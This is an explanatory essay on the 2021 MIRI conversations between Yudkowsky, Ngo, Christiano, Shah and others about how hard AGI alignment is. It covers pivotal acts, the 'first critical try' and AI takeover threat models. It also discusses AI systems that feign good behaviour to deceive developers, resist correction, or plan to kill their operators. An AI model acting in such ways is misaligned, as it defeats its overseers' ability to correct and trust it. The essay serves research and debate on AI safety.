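# The 2021 MIRI conversations on alignment difficulty: generalization, iteration and the attempts to bet

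## What were the 2021 conversations, and who took part?

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chat logs in which about a dozen researchers argued over how hard it will be to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and act across about as many domains as people can. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue what its developers intend, including when it is very capable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted the talks from September to November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and posted the logs almost unedited between November 2021 and February 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, thought humanity would very probably fail at alignment. Most of the people he argued with also worked on alignment, but they thought success was more likely than he did.

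### The field in autumn 2021

For much of its history, MIRI focused mainly on theory. Its researchers wanted a mathematical account of how a mind reasons and chooses before anyone built a powerful one. By the winter of the conversations, its work was more varied. In a newsletter from around January 2022, MIRI reported on a $1.2 million bounty for stories annotated with the thinking behind them and a small workshop about what makes some concepts better than others.

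Many researchers elsewhere had chosen prosaic alignment, trying to align AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Paul Christiano, one of Yudkowsky's chief opponents in the logs, proposed one such approach, called iterated amplification. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI model. Developers train a new model to reproduce the team's answers, the new model helps the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The hope is that human judgement will still guide work that no unaided human could check. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the interviewers noted that Christiano wanted aligned systems able to compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities.

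Researchers within MIRI also disagreed. Evan Hubinger, who worked there, posted an essay called *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* about five hours after the first log was published.

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky held a chat with a group of mostly anonymous invitees, which he later published with light edits. MIRI's overview page for the conversations summarizes his position in that chat: the situation looked "incredibly grim", the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising idea for changing that. In his view, success would require a "positive model violation", meaning that the world turned out to be more favorable in some way than his model predicted. He also used the word "miracle", as a deliberate exaggeration.

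People who worked on alignment every day did not share this view, and the conversations were an attempt to find out why. Yudkowsky opened the one on 5 September by saying that he thought alignment was "really actually quite extremely difficult", that some people seemed to disagree, and that they should settle the matter. He hoped to do so that day, but the discussion was still going on in late November.

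### The participants

The three people from MIRI in the logs are Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger, and Nate Soares, who ran the institute and moderated. *2021 MIRI Conversations* credits Bensinger with editing and posting the series, and Matthew Graves with helping format it.

The introduction to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the main outside speakers' affiliations. Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky's first opponent, had been a research engineer at DeepMind and had recently moved to OpenAI, where he worked on governance and forecasting. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit. Rohin Shah did alignment research at DeepMind and wrote a widely read digest of the field. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and had written a well-known forecast of when AGI would arrive. Carl Shulman was at Oxford's Future of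 Humanity Institute.

The conversations also include shorter contributions from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work; and Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher who later founded the AI evaluation group METR.

### How the talks worked

MIRI set up several private channels on Discord, a chat service. Usually two people exchanged messages live while others joined in occasionally. Ngo and Soares also wrote running summaries in shared documents, where participants left comments. Some speakers added second thoughts in November, before publication. The editors fixed typos, reordered some messages for clarity and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited. They cut nothing of substance, according to the introduction to the first log, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021). MIRI wanted to publish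 a raw record of how such arguments really go.

The logs are also very long. GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, estimates that the first log takes 99 minutes to read and the first four published take nearly four and a half hours.

| Talks held | Log | Subject | Posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–12 Sept 2021 | Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty | Whether people can safely use an AI strong enough to prevent a catastrophe | 15 Nov 2021 |
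| 14 Sept | Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains | Whether Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence yields predictions; how governments will cope | 18 Nov |
| 14–15 Sept | Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds" | Whether AI's impact will grow gradually or arrive suddenly | 22 Nov |
| 18–20 Sept | Soares, Tallinn, and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition | How an AI might behave well until it no longer needs to | Late Nov |
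| 20–21 Sept | Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | What each side's model predicts; computing power against new designs | 25 Nov |
| 21–22 Sept | Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress | Trend lines, scaling laws, economic effects | 4 Dec |
| 22–24 Sept | More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | Whether early prototypes have little impact; concrete predictions | Early Dec |
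| 23 Sept–2 Oct | Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism | Rules of thumb for forecasting any technology | Early Dec |
| 25 Sept | Ngo's view on alignment difficulty | Ngo's written case that narrow AI can excel at science; US–China coordination | 14 Dec |
| 4 Oct | Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts | "Shallow" cognition against deep generality | 21 Feb 2022 |
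| 19 Oct–27 Nov | Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence | Near-term forecasts; how human intelligence evolved | 23 Feb |
| 6–14 Nov | Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures | Why alignment might generalize less readily than capabilities | 28 Feb |
| From 28 Feb 2022 | Open discussion on LessWrong | Readers' questions to five of the speakers | 28 Feb |

The dates of the talks come from MIRI. The posting dates come from GreaterWrong for November, MIRI's blog (2021) for 4 and 14 December, and Peter Barnett (2025) for February. Barnett turned the logs into a podcast, *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The series also includes an essay by Yudkowsky attacking forecasts of AGI based on comparisons with the brain, including Cotra's, and a reply by Karnofsky.

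On 6 November Yudkowsky added a preface asking anyone who summarized the first log to write "Eliezer replied that" rather than call something his "main" idea or "primary" argument. He explained that he argues differently with different people, depending on which step they find hard to accept, so the point he pressed on Ngo may not be the one that matters most to him, and readers can only guess at the thinking behind his replies.

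The request is fair, but if no argument is the main one, an opponent who refutes one of them cannot tell how much Yudkowsky's overall view should change.

### The AI systems they had in mind

The speakers often referred to two systems, GPT-3 and MuZero. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, only to predict the next piece of text, but it could also translate, answer questions and write simple programs. DeepMind's MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being given the rules.

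Developers trained both by gradient descent. A computer measures how far a network's output is from what the developers wanted, calculates which small change to each of the network's internal numbers would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand or can tell how the network produces it just by looking at those numbers.

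GPT-3 had surprised Yudkowsky too. He told Ngo that it had a simpler design, and generalized more, than even he had argued for in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for many separate domains. But in a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he credited GPT-3 and MuZero with only "a weirdly shallow kind of generality", wider than a chimpanzee's in some respects and less intelligent. Ngo was more hopeful, because GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks without seeming to have any particular goals. He took that as some evidence that an AI could reason without having goals.

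### What both sides granted

In his second message of the first log, Ngo agreed that "humans trying to align arbitrarily capable AIs seems very difficult". He was more hopeful because he expected AI systems to do most of the work by the time the problem reached its hardest form, and he was unsure how hard it would be.

Shah went further. In number 171 of his digest, the *Alignment Newsletter* (2022), he reconstructed Yudkowsky's side of the argument roughly as follows:

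1. Developers will keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either the world ends or someone uses an AGI for a pivotal act, one that stops anybody else from ending it.
2. Both outcomes take plans with enormous effects, and the simplest way to get such plans is consequentialism. In the logs this word has nothing to do with ethics; it means searching over possible plans and selecting those whose outcomes score high.
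3. Developers select systems for impressive results. That selection will eventually produce powerful planners, but it does not settle what the planners aim at, and most aims give a planner reason to seek survival and power.
4. None of the remedies people have proposed gets around this.

Shah said he was in "violent agreement" that such reasoning is a major thing to be scared of, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will end up building systems that do it. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thought that partial safeguards might work until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act, and that it might not take much effort to point the planning at a tolerable goal. He also expected some coordination against the riskiest projects.

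The two camps' timelines for AGI differed less than one might expect. Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. Ngo, in Daniel Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, largely deferred to Cotra's report, whose median he remembered as about 2045 or 2050. The camps overlapped somewhat even on the speed of change. Christiano, the leading gradualist, told Alexander that he gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes far past human ability without years of large effects first. Most of the argument was therefore about the period before AI becomes overwhelmingly capable, and what developers could learn in it.

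### The two disputes

One dispute is over generalization, meaning what a trained system does in situations unlike those it was trained on. Developers might train good behaviour into a system weak enough for them to check, but the participants disagreed about whether the behaviour, or at least the method, would still work on a far stronger system. Yudkowsky expected many clever ideas to succeed on weak systems and then "blow up when you run them at superintelligent levels". Ngo and Shah thought that much more might carry over, or that it might not need to.

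The other dispute is over feedback. Christiano expected AI's effects on the world to build up over years. Alexander explained that this would give people time to test AIs slightly below human level and to bring governments on board, whereas a sudden jump would require them to have the theory ready in advance, without trial and error. Yudkowsky doubted that progress would be gradual. He also doubted that progress which looks smooth on a graph afterwards would feel smooth to people living through it.

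The disputes are separate, but each affects how much the other matters. Warnings from early systems are useful only if researchers have time to learn from them and the lessons apply to later systems.

### How readers took the logs

Probably few people have read all of the conversations, and summaries did much to spread them. In his summary, Shah wished the speakers had spent longer on whether AI that is not yet frightening could do better alignment research than people. He considered this a major crux, meaning a point that would change someone's overall view if they changed their mind about it. Alexander wrote two essays on the debates, starting with *Practically-a-book review* (2022), on Yudkowsky's exchange with Ngo. In the second, on the debate with Christiano, he was persuaded that the leap from chimpanzees to humans, one of Yudkowsky's favourite comparisons, deserves little weight as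 evidence about AI. He also thought both men kept lapsing into what he called reference class tennis, trading historical analogies that can support any conclusion.

Many of the complaints were about the format. A later reviewer on LessWrong thought the first log was perhaps the best of the series and full of important arguments, but found the style of argument "kind of closed off". Another reader, who wrote a digest of one log for a competition, said the speakers talked past each other and struggled to find predictions on which they differed. No77e regretted in a LessWrong post, *No77e's Shortform*, that the talks had not ended with a short, exact statement of the disagreements.

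Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wrote in his preface that he sometimes looked evasive because he had come with things to say and Ngo had come with questions. He had also told Ngo at the start that he tends to look for the step the other person has not realized is hard. In the open discussion that Bensinger (2022) started on LessWrong, the commenter Vaniver had mixed feelings about this habit, because Yudkowsky sometimes answers a view the other person does not hold.

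In the same thread, Christiano attributed the gulf to "moderate differences in functioning and large differences in communication style". Ngo had by then concluded that more debate would probably stall in the same way. He thought it would be more productive for someone to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to rederive its conclusions and explain them in a new way.

Barnett, who works at MIRI but made his podcast in a personal capacity, listened to the whole series again in 2025. In *AI Generated Podcast of the 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he called the speakers "very prescient" given that they were talking before AGI had wide attention. He thought it was becoming possible to judge Christiano's and Yudkowsky's predictions, and his rough impression was that neither was clearly ahead.

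## Why did Yudkowsky say alignment has to work on the first critical try?

People usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it. In his conversation with Ngo on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that this will not be possible with AGI. Sooner or later somebody will run the first AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned, and if it is misaligned, nobody will be left to fix it. He later called that first run the "first critical try".

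### The argument of 5 September 2021

Ngo had asked what types of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky's answer in Ngo and Yudkowsky runs over several messages and rests on four premises:

1. Once developers can build AGI and scale it to dangerously superhuman levels, there will be a window of three months to two years in which only a few actors have it. This is the best case, in which those few have the sense not to scale it up until it destroys the world.
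2. After the window, too many actors have AGI, and one of them does scale it up. Somebody therefore has to use an early AGI for a pivotal act that prevents this.
3. No AI weak enough to be safe can do this. If a pivotal act did not take superintelligence, people could go and do it today, and Yudkowsky knew of no such act.
4. At the level of ability that a pivotal act does take, one mistake kills everyone.

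Developers then have at most two years to align an AI at a level of ability where they could never safely test their methods, and they have to succeed on the first try.

Yudkowsky did not mean that failure was certain. When Ngo summarized him as thinking that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", he objected that this was "literally declaring for lying down and dying". He accepted the summary once Ngo added "on our current trajectory". He thought humanity was more than an order of magnitude away from surviving on that trajectory.

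Yudkowsky's standard for success was well short of perfection. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism he posted in June 2022, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that did its pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought almost all the difficulty lay in getting from near-certain extinction to odds like those.

### Melting GPUs, and the textbook from the future

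Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act was to "melt all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run AI. An AGI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and destroy the chips. He told Ngo that he did not favour this plan. The machines would have to cope with the complexity of the outside world, so getting an AI to design them safely would take far more alignment work than necessary. He had another act in mind for which an AI would be easier to align, but he did not name it.

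Yudkowsky used the example of burning all GPUs because he thought it would take roughly as much power as a real pivotal act and was about as far outside what politicians would consider. If someone was outraged, he could reply that he did not plan to do it. In *AGI Ruin* he described it as a "mild overestimate" of the power required.

He also told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little in principle. He said people could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5 if they had a textbook from 100 years in the future containing the simple methods that had turned out to work. In *AGI Ruin* he guessed that with such a textbook they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

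He illustrated what such a textbook would contain with an example from machine learning. Each artificial neuron in a network applies a small formula, the activation function, to its input. For decades most researchers used sigmoids, S-shaped curves that squeeze any number into a narrow range. During training, the error signal travels backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by the slope of the curve. A standard sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so after ten layers this factor alone cuts the signal to about a millionth or less, and the early layers hardly learn. The ReLU, which became popular much later, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope for positive inputs is 1, so multiplying by it doesn't shrink the signal.

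Sigmoid activation functions worked adequately in shallow neural networks but poorly in deep ones. Yudkowsky expected many clever alignment ideas to stop working in a similar way as AI grew stronger. But when sigmoids failed in deep networks, researchers could see that training had stalled and look for something better, and nobody was hurt. The analogy therefore supports his claim about the first critical try only if the equivalent failure in alignment would be fatal, or would go unnoticed until it was.

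### Does anyone have to perform a pivotal act?

Towards the end of the first session, Yudkowsky suggested that a wiser opponent might ask what knowledge, as opposed to ignorance, made alignment look doable. Ngo granted the point, but replied that the problem seemed to come from the pivotal-act framing, "which builds in doom by default". He did not elaborate, but presumably he meant that the framing assumes the world ends unless somebody performs one enormous feat. Anyone who accepts this has already accepted most of the pessimism, because any use of AI powerful enough to prevent the disaster would itself be a deadly risk, and anything more modest would not be enough.

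Ngo accepted the framing for the sake of discussion. He said he was quite uncertain about the geopolitics and about how much time would pass between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could end the world. He expected people to use the first roughly human-level systems to create great wealth and do useful science, and he expected the world to take AGI much more seriously by then.

Christiano attacked the framing directly nine months later. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), partly a response to *AGI Ruin*, he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. Aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research or demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned ones are. They could also use up what he called "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. No single one of these contributions has to be decisive. (The last works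 only if people let their aligned systems take such opportunities, and an unaligned AI would not wait for permission.)

Christiano also found the pivotal act unrealistic. He argued that a laboratory with enough hard power to take away the world's computers could dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret. He conceded that restricting AI through ordinary policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thought its chances were still much higher than the overall chance Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

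This answers the second premise well, because Yudkowsky was far more sceptical about governments than about a laboratory that would have to defy them. But Christiano agreed that a policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. In 2019 he had put the odds that humanity would meet such a challenge at about 50–50, and the response to COVID made him less confident.

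The length of the window also matters, and Yudkowsky did not explain his estimate of three months to two years. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He argued that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

Some critics think that a few more years would greatly change the odds. A commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its case, judged an AI takeover three times less likely in a world where people work with near-human AGIs for three years before those systems are obviously superintelligent. Yudkowsky's 2021 estimates do not rule out such a world, since he gave Ngo "less than 5 years" for the near-human phase. The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to comments on *A reply to MacAskill on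 If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought that people could affect how much time they get. He leaned towards thinking that somewhat faster progress now is mildly good, partly because it would slow the later explosion in AI ability and leave more time for alignment, though he said he often changes his mind about this.

### Could a safe AI do enough?

Yudkowsky argued that an AI must be powerful enough to stop others from destroying the world, as well as safe. He told Ngo that he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock were enough to save the world. In *AGI Ruin* he used the example of a sponge, which is harmless but does not prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He also wrote there that nobody has named a "pivotal weak act", weak enough to be safe but strong enough to stop every other AGI project, because no such act exists.

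Ngo offered two candidates on 8 September. An AI might help monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint one without either suspecting the other of secretly racing ahead. Or it might supply arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would frighten the most important decision-makers into slowing progress.

Yudkowsky rejected both ideas within minutes. He replied that countries would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that the monitoring they would accept could not prevent the world from ending once the know-how spread. He also argued that the AI did so little in that plan that people could ask why not carry it out now, though he added that nobody should try because it would backfire badly. He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain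 in which to attempt alignment. Ngo did not pursue the subject because he thought he had more to contribute on how minds work than on geopolitics, which he also found more sensitive to discuss in public.

The reply on monitoring poses a dilemma that recurs throughout the logs. People don't need an AGI for what they can do themselves, and an AGI that can do what they can't has to be powerful and therefore dangerous. The argument is weaker when applied to demonstrations of dangerous AI. In 2021 there was no dangerous AI to show a minister. Once there is one, an ordinary speaker can present evidence of what it did, which may persuade people without superhuman rhetoric. Yudkowsky's doubts about whether the minister would then act have more weight.

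In November, in Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky argued more generally that people believe in safe but sufficiently powerful systems because they describe them too abstractly. When asked how powerful an AGI that "just helps people" would be, someone may imagine it handing over complete recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology. When asked how safe it is, the same person imagines it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem. In his view, no single system has both properties, but people don't notice this unless someone writes down what the system is supposed to do.

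The test is useful for any proposal, including using an AI to do alignment research. It is awkward for Yudkowsky too, because he did not disclose his preferred pivotal act, so readers cannot check how capable an AI it would take.

Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about how a very capable AI would get its abilities. Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin* that developers cannot train an AI on millions of cheap, safe tasks and then rely on it to build nanotechnology. Christiano answered that early transformative systems will probably learn smaller tasks with quick feedback, and that large groups of people and AIs will then combine those skills into impressive projects, with people doing a smaller share of the work over time. If he is right, a big result does not require one mind that plans everything. Developers would still need to know that the whole collaboration is safe, and they could not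 learn that just by testing each skill separately.

### How fatal is one mistake?

Ngo asked on 8 September whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the fraction would have to be so small that the system never completed the thought.

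Shah thought there was more room for error. He distinguished the level of intelligence at which a misaligned AI causes extinction from the level at which an AI can perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky put the lethal level below the useful one. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah pointed out that many measures which do not solve alignment still raise the lethal level. For example, an AI that only states plans and leaves people to execute them could cause extinction only with a plan so complicated that the people following it did not realize where it was leading. If measures like this push the lethal level above the useful one, somebody could perform a pivotal act with an imperfectly aligned AI. Shah claimed only that this was "non-trivially probable", but that is enough to undermine near-certainty.

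Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from the work itself, so asking for safely weak systems that do "world-savingly strong tasks" is like asking for "nonwet water". Having humans carry out a plan powerful enough to save the world would not make it significantly safer, he argued, and an AI whose plans were too weak to have big consequences would be as useless as a rock.

Yudkowsky had described a measure of Shah's sort himself. In his first session with Ngo, he listed among his "obvious-to-me tactics" a cap on how much an AI can attend to at once. The operators would raise the cap slowly and stop as soon as the AI could do the job. He knew how such a cap might fail. Researchers had trained the language model Transformer-XL on stretches of about 380 tokens (pieces of text), as he remembered it, and found that it could handle about 4,000. He did not believe that all his tactics together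 made the problem safe, but he allowed that people might get away with this one some of the time. He and Shah therefore disagreed about how much such measures help, and neither had a way to quantify it.

Christiano doubted that the first critical try would look anything like the one Yudkowsky described. He argued that long before an AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have transformed human research and development. Only the second possibility is reassuring, because in the first the critical try comes sooner, with a weaker AI.

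### Two claims about the first try

In June 2022, Christiano began his list of disagreements with Yudkowsky by separating two claims that people had been arguing about under one name. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing about it from experiments and failures beforehand. He accused Yudkowsky of often equivocating between the two.

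The first claim is close to a definition. A try is critical if failure kills everyone, so nobody can repeat a failed one. The only factual part of the claim is that such a try will come. The second claim is about evidence, and Yudkowsky's pessimism depends much more on it, because a single attempt is far less frightening after years of relevant practice.

The accusation is not quite fair to *AGI Ruin*. Its third item, which introduces the first critical try, also says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems that will not kill them. But they cannot learn from a catastrophic error once they are running stronger ones. Yudkowsky wrote that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from this, although seven months earlier he had asked readers not to call any of his arguments the main one. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred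 years which bright ideas succeed. He counted the deadline as a separate difficulty. Either constraint alone, one try with unlimited time or unlimited safe retries before a deadline, would be a terrible challenge by historical standards.

In later items, he explains why he expected the early information to be of limited use. One of his examples is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers, which it can do only once it is fairly capable. If this is about the median problem in order of appearance, he wrote, then around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first arise naturally after deception has begun. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one, reproduce it in the right form and find a solution that also works when the problem arises naturally.

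Yudkowsky acknowledged that the "half" is a guess, since nobody has a list of the problems in the order they will appear. Christiano found the whole argument misleading. He replied that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, he argued, everyone dies whatever other problems are waiting, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the rest, so the fact that deception hides other problems does not change the overall odds. His argument holds if researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. The worrying case is a partial solution that looks complete, because the other problems would then stay hidden while the developers grew more confident.

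Christiano also denied that AI would change as abruptly as the argument implies. He wrote that no foreseeable way of building AI requires training a system at a low level of intelligence and then trusting it at a much higher one. Developers can keep training it as its intelligence gradually rises. Yudkowsky thought this would not be enough, partly because he expected sharp jumps in ability that would break several safety properties at once, and partly because he doubted that some of those properties, such as corrigibility (a willingness to be corrected or shut down), would survive in a very capable mind.

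Christiano was almost as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about companies' incentives to solve alignment. In most fields, failure forces people to settle their arguments. But he thought AI companies would probably be able to sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder" but had a much smaller effect on the scientific one. On this view, researchers can learn a great deal before the critical try, but companies don't have to wait until they have.

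### Before and after: the argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for the general public in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, quoted in full in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding.

Adler's review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the book's passage about the first try, which describes a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, the AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. After the gap, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work the first time after it.

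This version is simpler than the one Ngo heard because it does not depend on how many actors have AGI, how long a window lasts or whether anybody needs a pivotal act. It covers anyone who builds a superintelligence for any reason, so Christiano's objections to pivotal acts do not apply. It also does not require a single all-powerful machine. The online supplement, as quoted by a commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, puts the boundary at the point where "a superintelligence or set of superintelligences" could kill people if it preferred to. The argument now depends on how much conditions differ before and after that point.

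Clara Collier, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* critically in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, first tied the book's argument to "FOOM", an extremely rapid self-improvement of AI. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she agreed that this had been inaccurate. The version she stands by is that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. Jakub Kraus, writing in Lawfare in December 2025, also listed what happens before the first superhuman AI among three open questions that leave the book's thesis unproven.

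Other optimists reason by a kind of induction. If today's models are aligned, they can help people supervise the next generation, which is only slightly smarter, and that generation can help supervise the one after it. On this view, developers would face a long series of small first tries.

The commenter on the non-review replied to both objections. An AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try because it expects stronger rivals later, and its failure would warn people. But an AI that could take over with 95% confidence would still be in a significantly new environment, even if there had been earlier warnings. Yudkowsky had argued similarly in *AGI Ruin* that developers can train an AI not to take a staged opportunity to seize power, but the first AI to consider a real one will fully expect to win.

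Collier's objection is therefore too strong as stated. An AI's abilities can rise smoothly and still open up new kinds of options, just as a prisoner who grows slightly stronger each day will one day be able to break the lock. But gradual progress does weaken the case for near-certain doom. If the last AI before the gap closely resembles the first one after it, developers will know a great deal about the system they are about to trust, and the main thing they will not have seen is how it behaves when it could win.

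## Could AI that is too weak to be dangerous help solve alignment?

Ngo did not expect people to cross that gap without help. In his first session with Yudkowsky, he suggested discussing a particular pivotal act, using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. If an AI too weak to take over could do this, researchers might learn how to align more powerful AI before it was built.

Yudkowsky thought having an AI solve alignment would be even more dangerous than having one design nanomachines, because it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He argued that anybody able to run such a system safely should use it for an easier pivotal act first. Ngo said this looked like a crux for him, and they spent much of their first two sessions debating whether it was true.

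### Ngo's claim: more intelligent but less driven

Ngo thought that developers could build an AI that understood the world much better than people do but was much less "agentic", meaning roughly that it would lack large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for a long time. He pointed to pressures that shaped human minds but are absent when a network is trained to prove theorems. Human ancestors had to spend their days acting to survive, and their social lives rewarded those who sought power. They also passed through a "genomic bottleneck", in which children don't inherit what their parents have learned and so have to be good at working things out for themselves.

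Yudkowsky accepted much of this as a description of people. Ngo concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world, because evolution had optimized human brains very little for science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true, but said Ngo would overestimate how much easier it was until he knew what the two abilities had in common.

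Ngo described an AI trained to do scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It becomes very good at finding patterns in the data, but if developers run it for a month, it forgets what it is doing, much as GPT-3 lost track of what it was writing, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory. He expected this weakness to arise automatically if developers trained AI in environments where a long attention span was no advantage.

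The weakness would last only as long as developers chose to train AI with it. Companies have a strong reason to remove the weakness, because an AI that can work unattended for a month is worth more than one that loses track of its task after a day.

### Red cars, blue cars and deep patterns

Yudkowsky compared Ngo's proposal to building a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. He argued that leaving blue cars out of training won't prevent the system from being able to drive them, because the patterns it learns for driving red cars will be very close to the ones it needs for blue cars. Developers might manage to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. In his view, proving theorems, chipping stone handaxes and manipulating people overlap in the same way, because people reuse the same reasoning for all of them.

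He also explained why training would tend to find what these tasks share. A hard problem contains many smaller problems. A network could learn a separate solution to each, or it could learn "deep problem-solving patterns" that fit together and help with all of them. He expected many kinds of search to find the shared patterns first. His evidence was human evolution. Our ancestors gained an advantage from chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same genes later enabled people to build nuclear power plants, even though building them had played no part in our ancestors' reproductive success.

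GPT-3, on this account, had memorized huge numbers of shallow patterns instead. Failure on an example slightly outside the training data is the sign of a shallow pattern. Yudkowsky would have liked to say that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He admitted that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had already shown that these two abilities were awkwardly close together. The admission supports his claim that skills spread, but it makes the language models of the time look less shallow than he had suggested.

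The car comparison assumes the point in dispute. Everyone knows that paint has nothing to do with driving, but Ngo doubted that science and seizing power were so alike. He pointed out that people who don't know how different abilities work also make the opposite mistake of lumping them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

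Yudkowsky said repeatedly that he could not explain the deep patterns well, and that people might need homework exercises he had not managed to invent. In his second log with Yudkowsky, on 14 September, Ngo therefore asked what Yudkowsky's theory had successfully predicted in advance. He suspected that Yudkowsky was relying too heavily on one abstraction, as Yudkowsky had in 2008 when he stressed self-improving AI and overlooked how far AI could get without improving itself.

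Yudkowsky replied that the theory was too simple to produce surprising predictions, since it amounts to little more than the claim that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect. He offered the Apollo programme as evidence, because evolution trained humans to run around the savanna and they also went to the moon. Ngo was not satisfied with evidence that everyone already had when the theory was proposed. He explained in a public comment, quoted in Shah and Yudkowsky, that he asks for new predictions in order to tell well-defined abstractions from evocative metaphors.

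His request was reasonable because Yudkowsky himself counted only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and human beings. Neither can show how tightly science and power-seeking would be linked in a network that developers train on something else.

### The cat and the mouse

Yudkowsky's view was that consequentialism is the kind of thinking that makes an AI dangerous. In the logs, a consequentialist is something that looks for an action whose result gets a high score. The score can measure anything, including the number of paperclips in the world.

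In their second session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a cat catching a mouse. Whether the mouse runs left or right, the cat adjusts its movements and catches it. Something in the cat is in effect searching for movements that will catch the mouse. Ngo suggested that this search must happen between the visual cortex, which recognizes the mouse, and the motor cortex, which moves the limbs.

Yudkowsky thought it was spread much more widely. When a cat misses a mouse, small changes occur all over its brain, and the next time it uses the adjusted responses. These responses all point towards catching the mouse because past successes and failures shaped them. No part of the brain has to picture the future, so a researcher who inspected the neurons one at a time for signs of planning might find none. People learn this way too, but they also search through plans they imagine, which Yudkowsky thought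 was partly why humans have spaceships and cats do not.

He concluded that people should worry about strong search, whatever mechanism carries it out. He asked Ngo to imagine a broken time machine that produces whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but it may still produce instructions for nanomachines that kill its builders if those nanomachines would lead to more paperclips.

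Soares similarly argued in his notes on the session that some plans are frightening no matter who or what wrote them. His example was a start-up plan that would make you rich almost every time you tried it. To be that reliable, the plan would have to include ways around whatever obstacles arose, perhaps including superhumanly good methods for finding and exploiting your competitors' psychological weak points.

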